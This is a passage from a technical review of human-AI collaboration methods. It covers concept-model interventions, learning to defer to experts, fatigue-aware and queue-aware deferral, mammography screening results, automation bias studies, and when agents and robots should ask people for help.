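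Yáñez and colleagues applied the regression to some of the same images and to a task in which neuroscientists and language models tried to tell a real abstract from a version with altered results. Adding a person improved every team of machines on both tasks. When the regression ignored confidence, this gain was no longer reliable on the abstracts, but mixed teams performed no differently on the images, so asking for confidence may not always be worthwhile. The researchers avoided the strongest language models because a person can contribute little when paired with a far better model.

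In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gained little accuracy by combining people's answers with those of the language model GPT-5-mini. They gathered answers from over 420 people to questions on subjects from science to spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. Software that chose between the two answers by comparing confidence was right on 69.3% at best.

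People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the better answer would have reached only 77.8% accuracy. The software captured very little of that gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues picked one answer instead of merging the two, so this does not test the formula directly, but the formula predicts a small gain when the accuracy gap is 19 points.

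### What an intervention changes inside the model

In all these experiments, the person and the machine answered the same question. In a concept-based model, the person instead judges an intermediate feature, and the model uses that judgment to predict the final answer.

A concept bottleneck model makes its final prediction using only the features it has predicted. Suppose a simplified version for arthritis adds 3 × (chance of a bone spur) and 1 × (chance of a narrowed joint), subtracts 2, and treats the result as log-odds. With a spur at 80% and narrowing at 50%, the result is 0.9, or a 71% chance of arthritis. If the radiologist overwrites the spur with "absent", the chance of arthritis drops to 18%. If she could enter her 30% instead, the chance of arthritis would be 35%, and if the software entered the 63% from the Bayesian rule, it would be 60%. The choice of rule can therefore determine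 whether the patient is diagnosed with arthritis.

A concept embedding model, introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues in 2022, computes two lists of numbers for each feature, one for the feature being present and one for it being absent. It blends the lists according to the predicted probability that the feature is present. If that probability is 80%, the blend is 80% the "present" list and 20% the "absent" list, and an intervention changes those proportions. The lists can hold unlabeled details, which helps if developers haven't labeled every feature that matters.

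Both designs use the override rule, so whatever the person enters replaces the model's estimate. Collins and colleagues let people enter probabilities, but these also replaced the model's. If the model correctly gives a feature a 95% chance and the person answers 50% because she can't see it, the intervention discards a good estimate and adds no information. Some of the failures Collins and colleagues found may therefore come from the rule as well as the people.

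### Experiments with uncertain interventions

Collins and colleagues began with simulated doubt, which they could control exactly. Each example in their UMNIST dataset has ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the task is to count the ones. The features record whether each digit is a one. To add doubt, the researchers chose a setting δ and gave each one a random value between 1 − δ and 1, and each zero a random value between 0 and δ. They also blended each image with the opposite digit by a matching amount, making the digits harder to read. At δ = 0 every answer is certain, and at δ = 1 the values contain no information.

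Models trained on certain answers lost much of the benefit of interventions when the answers were even slightly uncertain. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. At δ = 0.4, ones average 0.8 and zeros average 0.2. If an example has eight ones and two zeros, the values add up to about 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8, so a model that learned to add them would answer 7 instead of 8.

Training on uncertain values can fix this. At δ = 0.4, n ones give an average total of 2 + 0.6n, so a model could learn to subtract 2 and divide by 0.6, which turns 6.8 back into 8. But the same correction would turn eight certain ones into a count of 10. Collins and colleagues found a "sweet spot" in which moderate uncertainty in training made models more robust, often even when it did not match the level in later inputs. Too much uncertainty was harmful.

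With only half of the UMNIST digits labeled, intervening made the bottleneck models less accurate, and uncertain answers reduced accuracy further. The embedding models were safer. This matters because most real datasets also leave out some relevant features.

They added doubt in the same way to CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, where the model must tell from 13 findings whether a scan is normal. Interventions again became less useful as doubt increased, and training with some doubt recovered part of the benefit. CheXpert also has its own "uncertain" labels. Giving these a value above zero instead of treating them as "absent" made interventions more useful, but including them in training had little effect, perhaps because they make up only 5% of the labels. Some also reflect problems in extracting the labels rather than a doctor's doubt.

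Collins and colleagues studied human doubt using the CUB bird photographs, whose annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Spreading an annotator's doubt over every option in a group made interventions substantially less useful than confining it to a few. Averaging the annotations for a whole species worked much better than using one person's answers, but part of that advantage is artificial, because looking up the species average requires already knowing the species.

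They compared two ways of choosing which feature to ask about next. Random picks one of the remaining features at random. Skyline tries out the person's answer about each remaining feature and picks the feature that most raises the probability of the right species. No real system could use Skyline, because it has to know the right species and the person's answers in advance, but it shows roughly how much a good choice of questions could achieve.

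The hardest test used the more detailed probabilities in CUB-S. Training on the coarser CUB labels only partly helped the models handle these probabilities. Even with Skyline choosing, some answers corrected the predicted species while others made a correct prediction wrong. Skyline has to pick something at every step, so it can make a prediction worse once the useful answers have run out.

### Later models that represent doubt

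Several later designs give the model better information about its uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates, for each feature, uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the input itself. A person is more likely to be able to help with the first kind. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the uncertainty of feature labels supplied by a language model instead of experts, and uses it in training. Earlier methods treated those labels as certain, which moves the oracle assumption from a person to a machine.

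*ReCBM* (2026) suggests that people could help without supplying an answer. In a simulation, the researchers reversed some of the model's feature predictions, so that some wrong ones were marked as certain and some right ones as doubtful. They then corrected only the certainty marks. The model recovered more of the true features and became more accurate at its main task. Someone who couldn't see a bird's tail might help by reporting that the model couldn't have seen it either. But the simulation used the true answers to decide which marks to change, and a real user would sometimes flag the wrong ones.

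Other researchers have looked for a usable substitute for Skyline. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tests a policy of asking about the features predicted with the lowest confidence, and simulates the replies by inserting true values. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, instead ask about the features most likely to change the final prediction, which avoids wasting questions on features that are uncertain but irrelevant. Pugnana and colleagues train a model to select which features to hand over to a fallible person, whom they simulate.

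Skirzyński and colleagues also account for the effort of answering the model's questions. They measure work saved as the share of cases the model handles minus the average share of features people check. If questions raise the share handled from 20% to 40%, and people check 10% of the features on average, the work saved rises from 20% to 30%. If people had to check 25%, it would fall to 15% and asking would not be worthwhile. They use invented robots and Sudoku boards, which lets them control both the errors in the labels and the source of the corrections. Of the 123 papers on concept-based models that they surveyed, 72 used the same real dataset, CUB.

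Making a model more responsive to correction also makes it more vulnerable to bad corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose predictions depended more on their labeled features gained more from correct interventions and lost more from wrong ones. Experiments that insert only true values measure the gains but not the losses, so they could lead a hospital to choose a model that is riskier when real doctors correct it.

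### Corrections from real people

Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave language models the features that CUB's annotators had recorded and asked which of seven, eight or nine species the bird was. In one condition, they included the annotator's certainty mark with each feature, without converting "probably" into a number. The marks improved the results of all three text-only models, by up to 7.84 points on a 100-point score that averages performance over the species. Models that could also see the photograph gained at most 2.07 points.

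The annotations came from real people, as in CUB-S, but nobody interacted with the models. Live users behave differently, partly because they can see how the prediction changes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 dermatology experts diagnose images of skin conditions with a bottleneck model, using a slider to change each feature. The experts made 93 changes. Of these, 48 looked like corrections, in which an expert moved a slider once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1. In the other 45, they chose a middle value or moved the same slider repeatedly, often to see what would happen. A value of 0.6 from a live user may therefore be an experiment rather than a belief, in which case it would be a mistake to multiply it into the odds.

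The experts' changes often made the features more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues think the model weighed the features differently from the experts. Experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who did not were right 78.0% of the time, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a similar model, but interventions did not significantly improve the players' decisions either.

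Bogani and colleagues criticize the sliders for inviting intermediate values on features that are either present or absent, and their own participants could only switch features on or off. In their bird study, people who could edit the features were right 83% of the time, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who made at least one edit, accuracy was 86%, significantly better than 79%, though people who chose to edit may have been more motivated. The same exclusion made no difference in the email study. In both their studies and those of Furby and colleagues, the user's value replaced the model's, so it is still unknown whether live users would do better with software that combined the two.

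## Choosing which cases to hand to a person

Combining a person's judgment with the model's takes the person's time on every case. If the model is nearly always right on most cases, it makes sense to let it decide those alone and leave the rest to the person, but telling the two groups apart is difficult.

Handing over only the uncertain cases can save people a lot of time. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) describe a system for sorting photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. About seven in ten of the photographs contain no animal. The model sorts most photographs by itself and hands over the 1% whose scores fall in an uncertain range. The researchers estimate that people would spend at most three hours a month on this task instead of 302.

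### The reject option

Selective prediction means letting a model decline to answer. The classic rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between accuracy and the number of rejected cases in 1970. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains that this approach assigns a fixed penalty c to every rejected case, on a scale where a mistake has a penalty of 1. The model should answer only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.03, for example, the model answers when it is at least 97% sure. Some developers instead limit the share of cases that the model may reject, for example to the least certain 10%.

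Both versions use only the model's confidence, which is reasonable if a rejected case carries the same penalty whatever happens to it next. But a person who takes over a case may get it wrong, and a fixed penalty treats her as equally reliable on every case. If the penalty covers only her time, Chow's rule makes the oracle assumption that she is always right.

People often struggle with the same cases as the model, as Collins and colleagues warned. Bondi and colleagues asked people to judge photographs that the model had handed over, without showing them its prediction. Participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had misclassified, about the rate expected by chance.

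### The learning-to-defer rule

Learning to defer adds the person's accuracy to the comparison. For a case x, let p_M(x) be the chance that the model's best answer is right, p_E(x) the chance that the expert is right, and c the cost of asking her. If the model decides, the expected loss is 1 − p_M(x). If the expert decides, it is 1 − p_E(x) + c. The system should hand over the case when the expert's loss is no larger:

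$$1 - p_E(x) + c \le 1 - p_M(x), \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p_E(x) - c \ge p_M(x).$$

Setting p_E(x) to 1 for every case turns this back into Chow's rule.

Suppose the model is 82% sure of its reading of a scan, and the hospital would accept three more mistakes per 100 scans to avoid asking a radiologist about all 100. She is right on 88% of scans like this one in the morning and on 80% late in her shift.

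| Who decides | Chance of a mistake | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18 points | 0 | 18 |
| Radiologist in the morning | 12 points | 3 | 15 |
| Radiologist late in her shift | 20 points | 3 | 23 |

The radiologist should get the scan in the morning but not late in her shift. Chow's rule would hand it over both times, because the model's 82% confidence is below the 97% threshold. The new rule can also leave a case with the model when the model is very unsure. If a scan is so blurred that the model is 60% sure and the radiologist would be right 55% of the time, asking her makes an error more likely, even if her time costs nothing.

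The rule needs an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each kind of case, not only overall, so a developer must have a record of the expert's past answers alongside the correct answers.

### Training a model to defer

Developers could train a model in the usual way, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a model with limited capacity then uses some of it on cases that the expert will handle anyway.

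For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 cases belong to a group that the expert always gets right. A simple model trained on all the cases might be right on 70% of each group. If the expert takes her 600 and the model takes the other 400, they get 600 + 280 = 880 right. A model trained to leave the 600 to her could concentrate on the other 400, and if it got 95% of those right, the total would be 980. But that model might be almost useless on the expert's 600 cases, so a hospital that relied on it would need a plan for when she is away.

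Training both parts together requires a suitable loss, the quantity that training reduces. Minimizing the number of mistakes the whole system makes is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag use a surrogate loss, a smoother formula whose minimum gives the same decisions.

They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, written ⊥. The model gives a probability q to every label and to "defer", and these add up to 1. For a training case with true label y, on which the expert answered m, the loss is

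$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_\perp.$$

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the true label. **1**[m = y] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong, so the second term rewards deferring only on cases that she got right. On those cases, raising the probability of "defer" leaves less for the true label. When she was wrong, giving any probability to "defer" increases the loss.

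At the minimum, the probability of each label is its true chance divided by 1 + p_E(x), and the probability of "defer" is p_E(x) divided by the same number. If the model's 82% in the scan example is the chance of disease, the chance of no disease is 18%.

| Radiologist's accuracy | Disease | No disease | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 43.6% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| 80% | 45.6% | 10.0% | 44.4% |

The system takes the option with the highest probability, so it defers in the first row and answers "disease" in the second. These figures leave out the penalty for asking a person. To include it, Mozannar and Sontag weight each option by how far its penalty falls below the largest one.

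Minimizing the loss provably leads to the best possible rule, but the proof assumes that the model can represent any rule. A developer with a limited model and a few thousand of the expert's past answers still has to test whether the system defers on the right cases.

### Handing over features as well as answers

A concept-based model can defer to a person on a single feature instead of the whole case. Pugnana and colleagues' Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models do this by giving each feature, and the final answer, its own "defer" option. The training loss is the sum of a separate deferral loss for each. The guarantee carries over to the sum only if the predictors share no adjustable parameters, so Pugnana and colleagues train them independently, which can slightly reduce accuracy.

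In an experiment with simulated people of varying accuracy, the model left every final decision to the perfect expert when the penalty for deferring was below 0.05. It made about 30% of the final decisions itself when the penalty was 0.05, and about 83% when it was 0.15.

Handing every case to an expert makes sense if the expert is perfect and consulting them takes almost no time or money. It becomes over-deferral when the penalty for deferring is set too low for a real expert, who gets tired and has other work. Pugnana and colleagues also warn that the training method can push a model to defer almost always when the person has a large advantage, and they use a modified loss to limit this. Even so, a modest change in the penalty reduced the person's share of decisions from 70% to 17%. A hospital would have to set the penalty carefully, and there is no obvious way to measure how many mistakes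 a minute of a radiologist's time is worth.

Results were less encouraging on the CUB bird photographs, where being able to ask a simulated person about features as well as the species brought no clear gain in accuracy over asking about the species alone. The simulated person always named the right species but made errors about features, based on the original annotators' recorded doubts.

Letting the system ask a person about both the features and the final answer helped in an experiment on small photographs of animals and vehicles, where the listed features did not distinguish deer from cats. When deferring carried no penalty, the system was right 98.4% of the time and still made 82% of the final decisions itself. It was right about 91% to 92% of the time when it could ask about only one of the two. The final answers it asked for came from real annotators, but the answers about features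 were always correct.

### Experts who tire

The radiologist in the worked example was less accurate late in her shift, and real radiologists' accuracy can change by more. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, an increase from about 173 to 283 false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women.

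Mou and colleagues keep the same deferral rule but let the expert's accuracy vary with time, so p_E(x) becomes p_E(x, t). One version of their system learns a separate "defer" output for each position in a working session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. In use, the system updates the second input only after she answers a case it handed to her.

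Ordinary learning to defer does not account for time. The experiments tested both versions on CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators.

| Annotator the simulation followed | Ordinary learning to defer | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

They also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This check is useful because real people find some images harder than others, while the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on the time.

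Most of the benefit came from learning the usual daily pattern. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. That information mattered more when the simulated expert had an unexpected bad spell, which is probably when a hospital would need it most.

The evidence for medicine is weaker. Mou and colleagues used a study of trainees to simulate a radiologist who reads chest x-rays and tires over a working week. In this test, the chance that the system ranks a scan with a finding above one without it rose from 0.792 to about 0.837. But they had amplified the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real department could be much smaller. They say the system needs testing with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

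A system like this also keeps a record of when each employee makes mistakes. Mou and colleagues recommend using these records only for deferral, and letting experts override the system when it takes cases away from them. If fatigue follows a predictable schedule, a hospital could try moving difficult scans to the early morning or adding a break, neither of which requires a new model.

### Limited time and growing queues

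Each case handed to the expert may delay the ones behind it, so a fixed penalty for asking is appropriate only if she is free whenever the system needs her. Suppose each scan already waiting adds 1 point to the penalty in the worked example. With nothing waiting, the morning radiologist gets the scan, because 88 − 3 = 85 is above the model's 82. With four scans waiting, the penalty is 7 points, and the model keeps the scan because 88 − 7 = 81 is below 82.

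Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model that shares a queue of experts. The system hands over an answer when its chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of one more case in the queue}}{\text{cost of a mistake}}.$$

The numerator includes the expert's fee and the extra waiting that the case would cause, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. In the experiments, the fee was a quarter of the cost of a mistake, each waiting case added 3% of that cost per round, and the experts had a 35% chance of clearing one case in each round. With these figures, the formula for the last question in a run gives a threshold of 69% when the queue is empty and 44% when it holds three cases.

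Lowering the threshold when the experts are busiest may be the best use of their limited time, but it lets more of the model's mistakes through. This could be dangerous in an emergency department, where a busy hour may also bring the sickest patients. A manager might prefer to call in another doctor when the threshold falls too far.

Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. If experts can make mistakes, a long queue could lead to more of them by making the experts hurry, and the system would have to account for lower accuracy as well as longer waits.

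### Learning only from the cases a person sees

Saketos and colleagues' system also has to learn how reliable the model is while the system is running. It gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it, and only after the case has waited in the queue. If the first few reviewed answers of some type happen to be right, the system may stop sending that type for review, and it would then get no feedback that could correct an overestimate of the model's reliability.

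The algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, if experts have reviewed ten answers of one type and found nine right, it assumes an accuracy of about 15% for that type. After 1,000 reviews with 900 right, it assumes about 84%. It therefore asks experts often at first and less often as reviews accumulate.

A model's own confidence can be misleading. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 agreed, and below that level the amount of agreement barely predicted whether the answer was right. They then measured each method's extra cost compared with a rule that was given the true accuracies from the start. Taking the model's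 confidence at face value led to 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as the best version of their algorithm.

The same problem arises with human experts. If a system stops handing cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered. The method Dang and colleagues use would avoid this by occasionally choosing at random, but it chooses among the model's possible answers as well as the experts on duty, and deliberately using a random diagnosis would be unacceptable in a hospital. It would be safer to send the radiologist a small random sample of the scans that the model would otherwise have decided alone, which would provide evidence about both her and the model.

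### Correcting an expert's answer instead of adopting it

Ordinary learning to defer uses the expert's answer unchanged, so an expert with a steady bias looks less useful than she is. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who follows daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high.

Suppose a forecaster's temperature predictions are 3 degrees too high on average, with a further random error of about 1 degree. Her average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. If the system's squared error is 4 and asking her adds a penalty of 1, she seems a poor choice, with a total of 11 against the system's 4. Subtracting 3 degrees from each of her predictions reduces her squared error to 1 and her total to 2.

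Montreuil and colleagues' method learns a correction for each expert from how much her answers differ from the system's own predictions. It must decide whether to ask an expert before seeing her answer, and its early corrections are poor. An expert could therefore seem not worth asking only because the system has not yet learned to correct her, and it could not learn to if it stopped asking. The algorithm allows for this by rating experts more highly while their corrections are still uncertain.

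On four streams of test data, the system that adjusted experts' answers had a combined total of prediction errors and fees about 2% to 7% lower than the best of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. However, the experts were computer models or simulated sensors, and the system learned the true value after every prediction. A radiologist's bias may change once she knows that software is adjusting her answers, and the correct reading of a scan may not be known for years.

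The error tables and calibration curves described earlier could similarly be used to correct the radiologist's yes-or-no answers. The deferral rule should then use the accuracy of the corrected answers, which could be much higher than the radiologist's own accuracy.

### Mammography screening

Breast cancer screening is a natural setting for deferral because most women screened do not have cancer and radiologists are scarce. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues introduced an early deferral system, CoDoC, in 2023. It took an existing AI system's confidence score for each scan and learned from past cases with known diagnoses at which scores clinicians had been more reliable than the AI. CoDoC thus applies the learning-to-defer rule to a model that has already been trained. The team evaluated it on old records, so they had to assume that clinicians would read a scan the same way if they knew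 the AI had handed it to them.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) simulated a related design called decision referral. The AI classified mammograms as normal or suspicious, and two thresholds separated its confident classifications from uncertain ones. Radiologists received the suspicious and uncertain mammograms without the AI's classification, but a "safety net" could issue a warning about those confidently classified as suspicious. This study also used decisions radiologists had made earlier, without AI.

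A German study called PRAIM then tried a similar approach in ordinary practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that the study covered 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites, using machines from five manufacturers. The AI marked mammograms it was confident were normal, operated a safety net for those it was confident were suspicious, and gave no prediction on the rest. The radiologists received training in interpreting the AI's recommendations before they saw any.

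*Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review, summarizes the results of a study that included 463,094 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023. Of these women, 260,739 had AI-supported readings. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, 17.6% more than in the group without AI, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. They also recalled a slightly smaller share of women for further tests, and a larger share of those they recalled had cancer.

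These are strong results for AI support in a national program, and they come from working radiologists instead of a simulation. They are less informative about deferral. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the AI never decided a case alone. It withheld predictions when its own confidence was low, as in Chow's rule, without estimating whether a particular radiologist would do better. And because the comparison covers the whole system, it doesn't show the separate effects of withholding uncertain predictions and of the safety net.

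PRAIM was not a randomized trial either. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of readings may have differed in other ways, though the analysis adjusted for some of these differences. Finding more cancers also does not necessarily prevent more deaths, since some tumors grow too slowly to cause harm.

### What the person knows about the deferral

Developers usually estimate p_E(x) from answers that people gave before the system existed. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people are just as accurate when they know that a model has handed them a case. They showed 198 people recruited online 80 photographs each that the model had deferred, and asked them whether each one showed an animal. They chose the photographs so that the model's prediction was right on exactly half of them.

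Each person saw some photographs with no message, some with a message that the model had deferred, some with the model's prediction, and some with both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrated harder because they took the message as a sign that the photograph was difficult, but they did not test this explanation.

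Showing the prediction had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% when averaged over the conditions with and without the deferral message. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model's correct answers, so its wrong answers could change more of their decisions.

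This suggests telling people that a model has deferred and hiding its prediction. But Bondi and colleagues did not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks, and a later study found that telling clinicians that a model has deferred can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written descriptions of real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to choose treatments. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment.

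Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of these six involved at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, and almost all of these predictions were wrong. One group of clinicians saw them. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place, along with the AI's remaining predictions. The table covers only the decisions with predictions marked as potentially harmful.

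| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments, about the same share as when they saw the wrong predictions. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

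Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making each participant confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The predictions that remained visible may also have drawn attention away from the conditions on which the AI deferred. Bondi and colleagues' task had only one question per photograph, so neither problem could arise in the same way.

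Experience with such tools might help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so training people to use the tool may not produce the same benefit.

A deferral rule that relies on old records can therefore hand over the wrong cases. In the worked example, the morning radiologist's 88% accuracy was high enough to justify deferring to her despite a 3-point penalty. If being told that the model had deferred lowered her accuracy to 84%, her score after the penalty would be 81, and the hospital would do better to keep the model's answer.

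## Choosing when to interrupt a person with a question

A system that defers leaves the whole decision to a person. It could instead ask her for one missing fact and decide the rest itself. For example, an AI agent booking a flight to London may need to know whether the user would accept a layover, but she doesn't want to compare forty flights herself. An agent can be missing several such facts in a single task, and each question interrupts someone who delegated the task to save time.

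### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision is likely to be with an answer than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when an agent should ask. Let b be the agent's current estimate of what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action under that estimate. If the reply to question q is y, the estimate becomes b_y. With a cost c for each interruption, the net value of the question is

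$$\sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c.$$

The agent asks the question whose benefit most outweighs the interruption, and acts once no question is worth interrupting the person for. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. For example, if every flight to London that day is nonstop, the user's opinion of layovers can't change the booking.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options and its best guess is right 60% of the time. A mistake adds a loss of 100, and asking a person adds a loss of 10. Guessing has an expected loss of 40. If the person is right with probability r and the agent follows her answer, asking has an expected loss of 10 + 100(1 − r). This is below 40 only if she is right more than 70% of the time.

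| How often the person is right | Expected loss after asking | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (an oracle) | 10 | 30 |
| 90% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 10 |
| 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | −10 |

A person who is right 80% of the time provides only a third of the gain that an oracle would. A developer who assumed an oracle would also make the agent ask too often, because asking an oracle is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than 90% sure, but asking this person is worthwhile only below 70%. This threshold follows from the learning-to-defer rule, which Shaikh (2026) derives in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for a small language model that can pass a problem to a stronger one. Shaikh also proves that the rule's losses depend on how well calibrated the small model's estimate is, since a model that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for help.

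An agent can ask a person a question and still act on its own guess if she is unsure of her answer. Suppose the agent's guess is right 60% of the time, a wrong action adds a loss of 100, and asking adds a loss of 10. The person feels sure about half of the questions. She is right 90% of the time when she feels sure and 50% when she doesn't, or 70% overall. If the agent follows all her answers, its expected loss is 40, the same as if it had guessed without asking. If she also reports whether she is sure, the agent can use its own guess when she isn't. It is then right 75% of the time and its expected loss falls to 35, which makes the question worth asking.

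Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate all the probabilities in the formula, including how the user would probably reply. They tested this with simulated replies on guessing animals, diagnosing patients, recommending flights and online shopping. They valued a correct diagnosis ten times as highly as a correct animal guess, so the same uncertainty justified more questions about a patient. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. It could also allow for human error, because the model can assign probability to incorrect replies. If it estimated a one-in-five chance that a user would misremember her budget, the calculated value of asking about it would fall.

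### Robots that ask for help

A developer may want a guarantee about how often the system succeeds instead of an estimate of what each question is worth. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential early method for providing such a guarantee for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

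KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single prediction with a set of plausible ones:

1. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score.
2. Beforehand, the developer runs the model on about 400 example scenarios with known right answers, and records its confidence in the right option each time.
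3. For a target success rate of 85%, the developer finds the score that the right option reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples.
4. In a new scenario, the prediction set contains every option that reaches this score. If only one does, the robot acts. Otherwise it shows the person the set and asks her to choose.

If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both bowls are in the set, so the robot asks. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, it picks up the plastic bowl.

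The set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the failure rate the developer accepts. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as new scenarios resemble the examples. A worse model just produces larger sets and more questions. In a kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials and chose a correct plan in 87%. When it never asked, it chose a correct plan in 62%. GPT-3.5, which tended to favor certain answer letters, still met the target but needed help 86% of the time.

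The guarantee covers only whether the right option is in the set. For the task to succeed, the person also has to choose it. Ren and colleagues assume that she always does, and leave human error to future work. If the robot asks in a share h of tasks and she chooses wrongly in a share e of those, the guarantee weakens to

$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - he.$$

If the target is 85%, the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks, and the person gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is 78%. Lowering ε would make the sets larger, so the robot would ask more often and the person would have more chances to err. A target of 95% would be impossible to meet, because the person's mistakes alone would cause 6.7% of tasks to fail.

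A person's error rate depends on the question. She can hardly be wrong about which bowl she meant, but she could easily be wrong about whether it is safe to microwave. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that researchers know little about how people use prediction sets, so a developer can't assume that a shorter list of options makes her more accurate. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) sets a second limit, on how often the robot asks. This limit is meant to avoid overburdening the person, but it also limits the damage from her mistakes. If the robot asked in at most 30% of tasks and she answered wrongly 10% of the time, her errors could spoil no more than 3% of tasks.

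### Whether agents ask at the right time

Unlike KnowNo's robots, which had a short list of options from the start, an agent fixing a large piece of software may discover that something is missing only after an hour of work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents ask in such situations. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries, and inserted 1,131 "blockers", usually three to five per task. Of these, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without being told what "quick" means.

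The agents could send questions to a simulated human, a language model that compared each question with a list of blockers. It returned the stored answer if the question targeted one of them, and "irrelevant question" if it didn't. Most blockers became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the SQL blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

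Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision, the share that targeted a blocker, and recall, the share of blockers that the agent asked about. Ask-F1 combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

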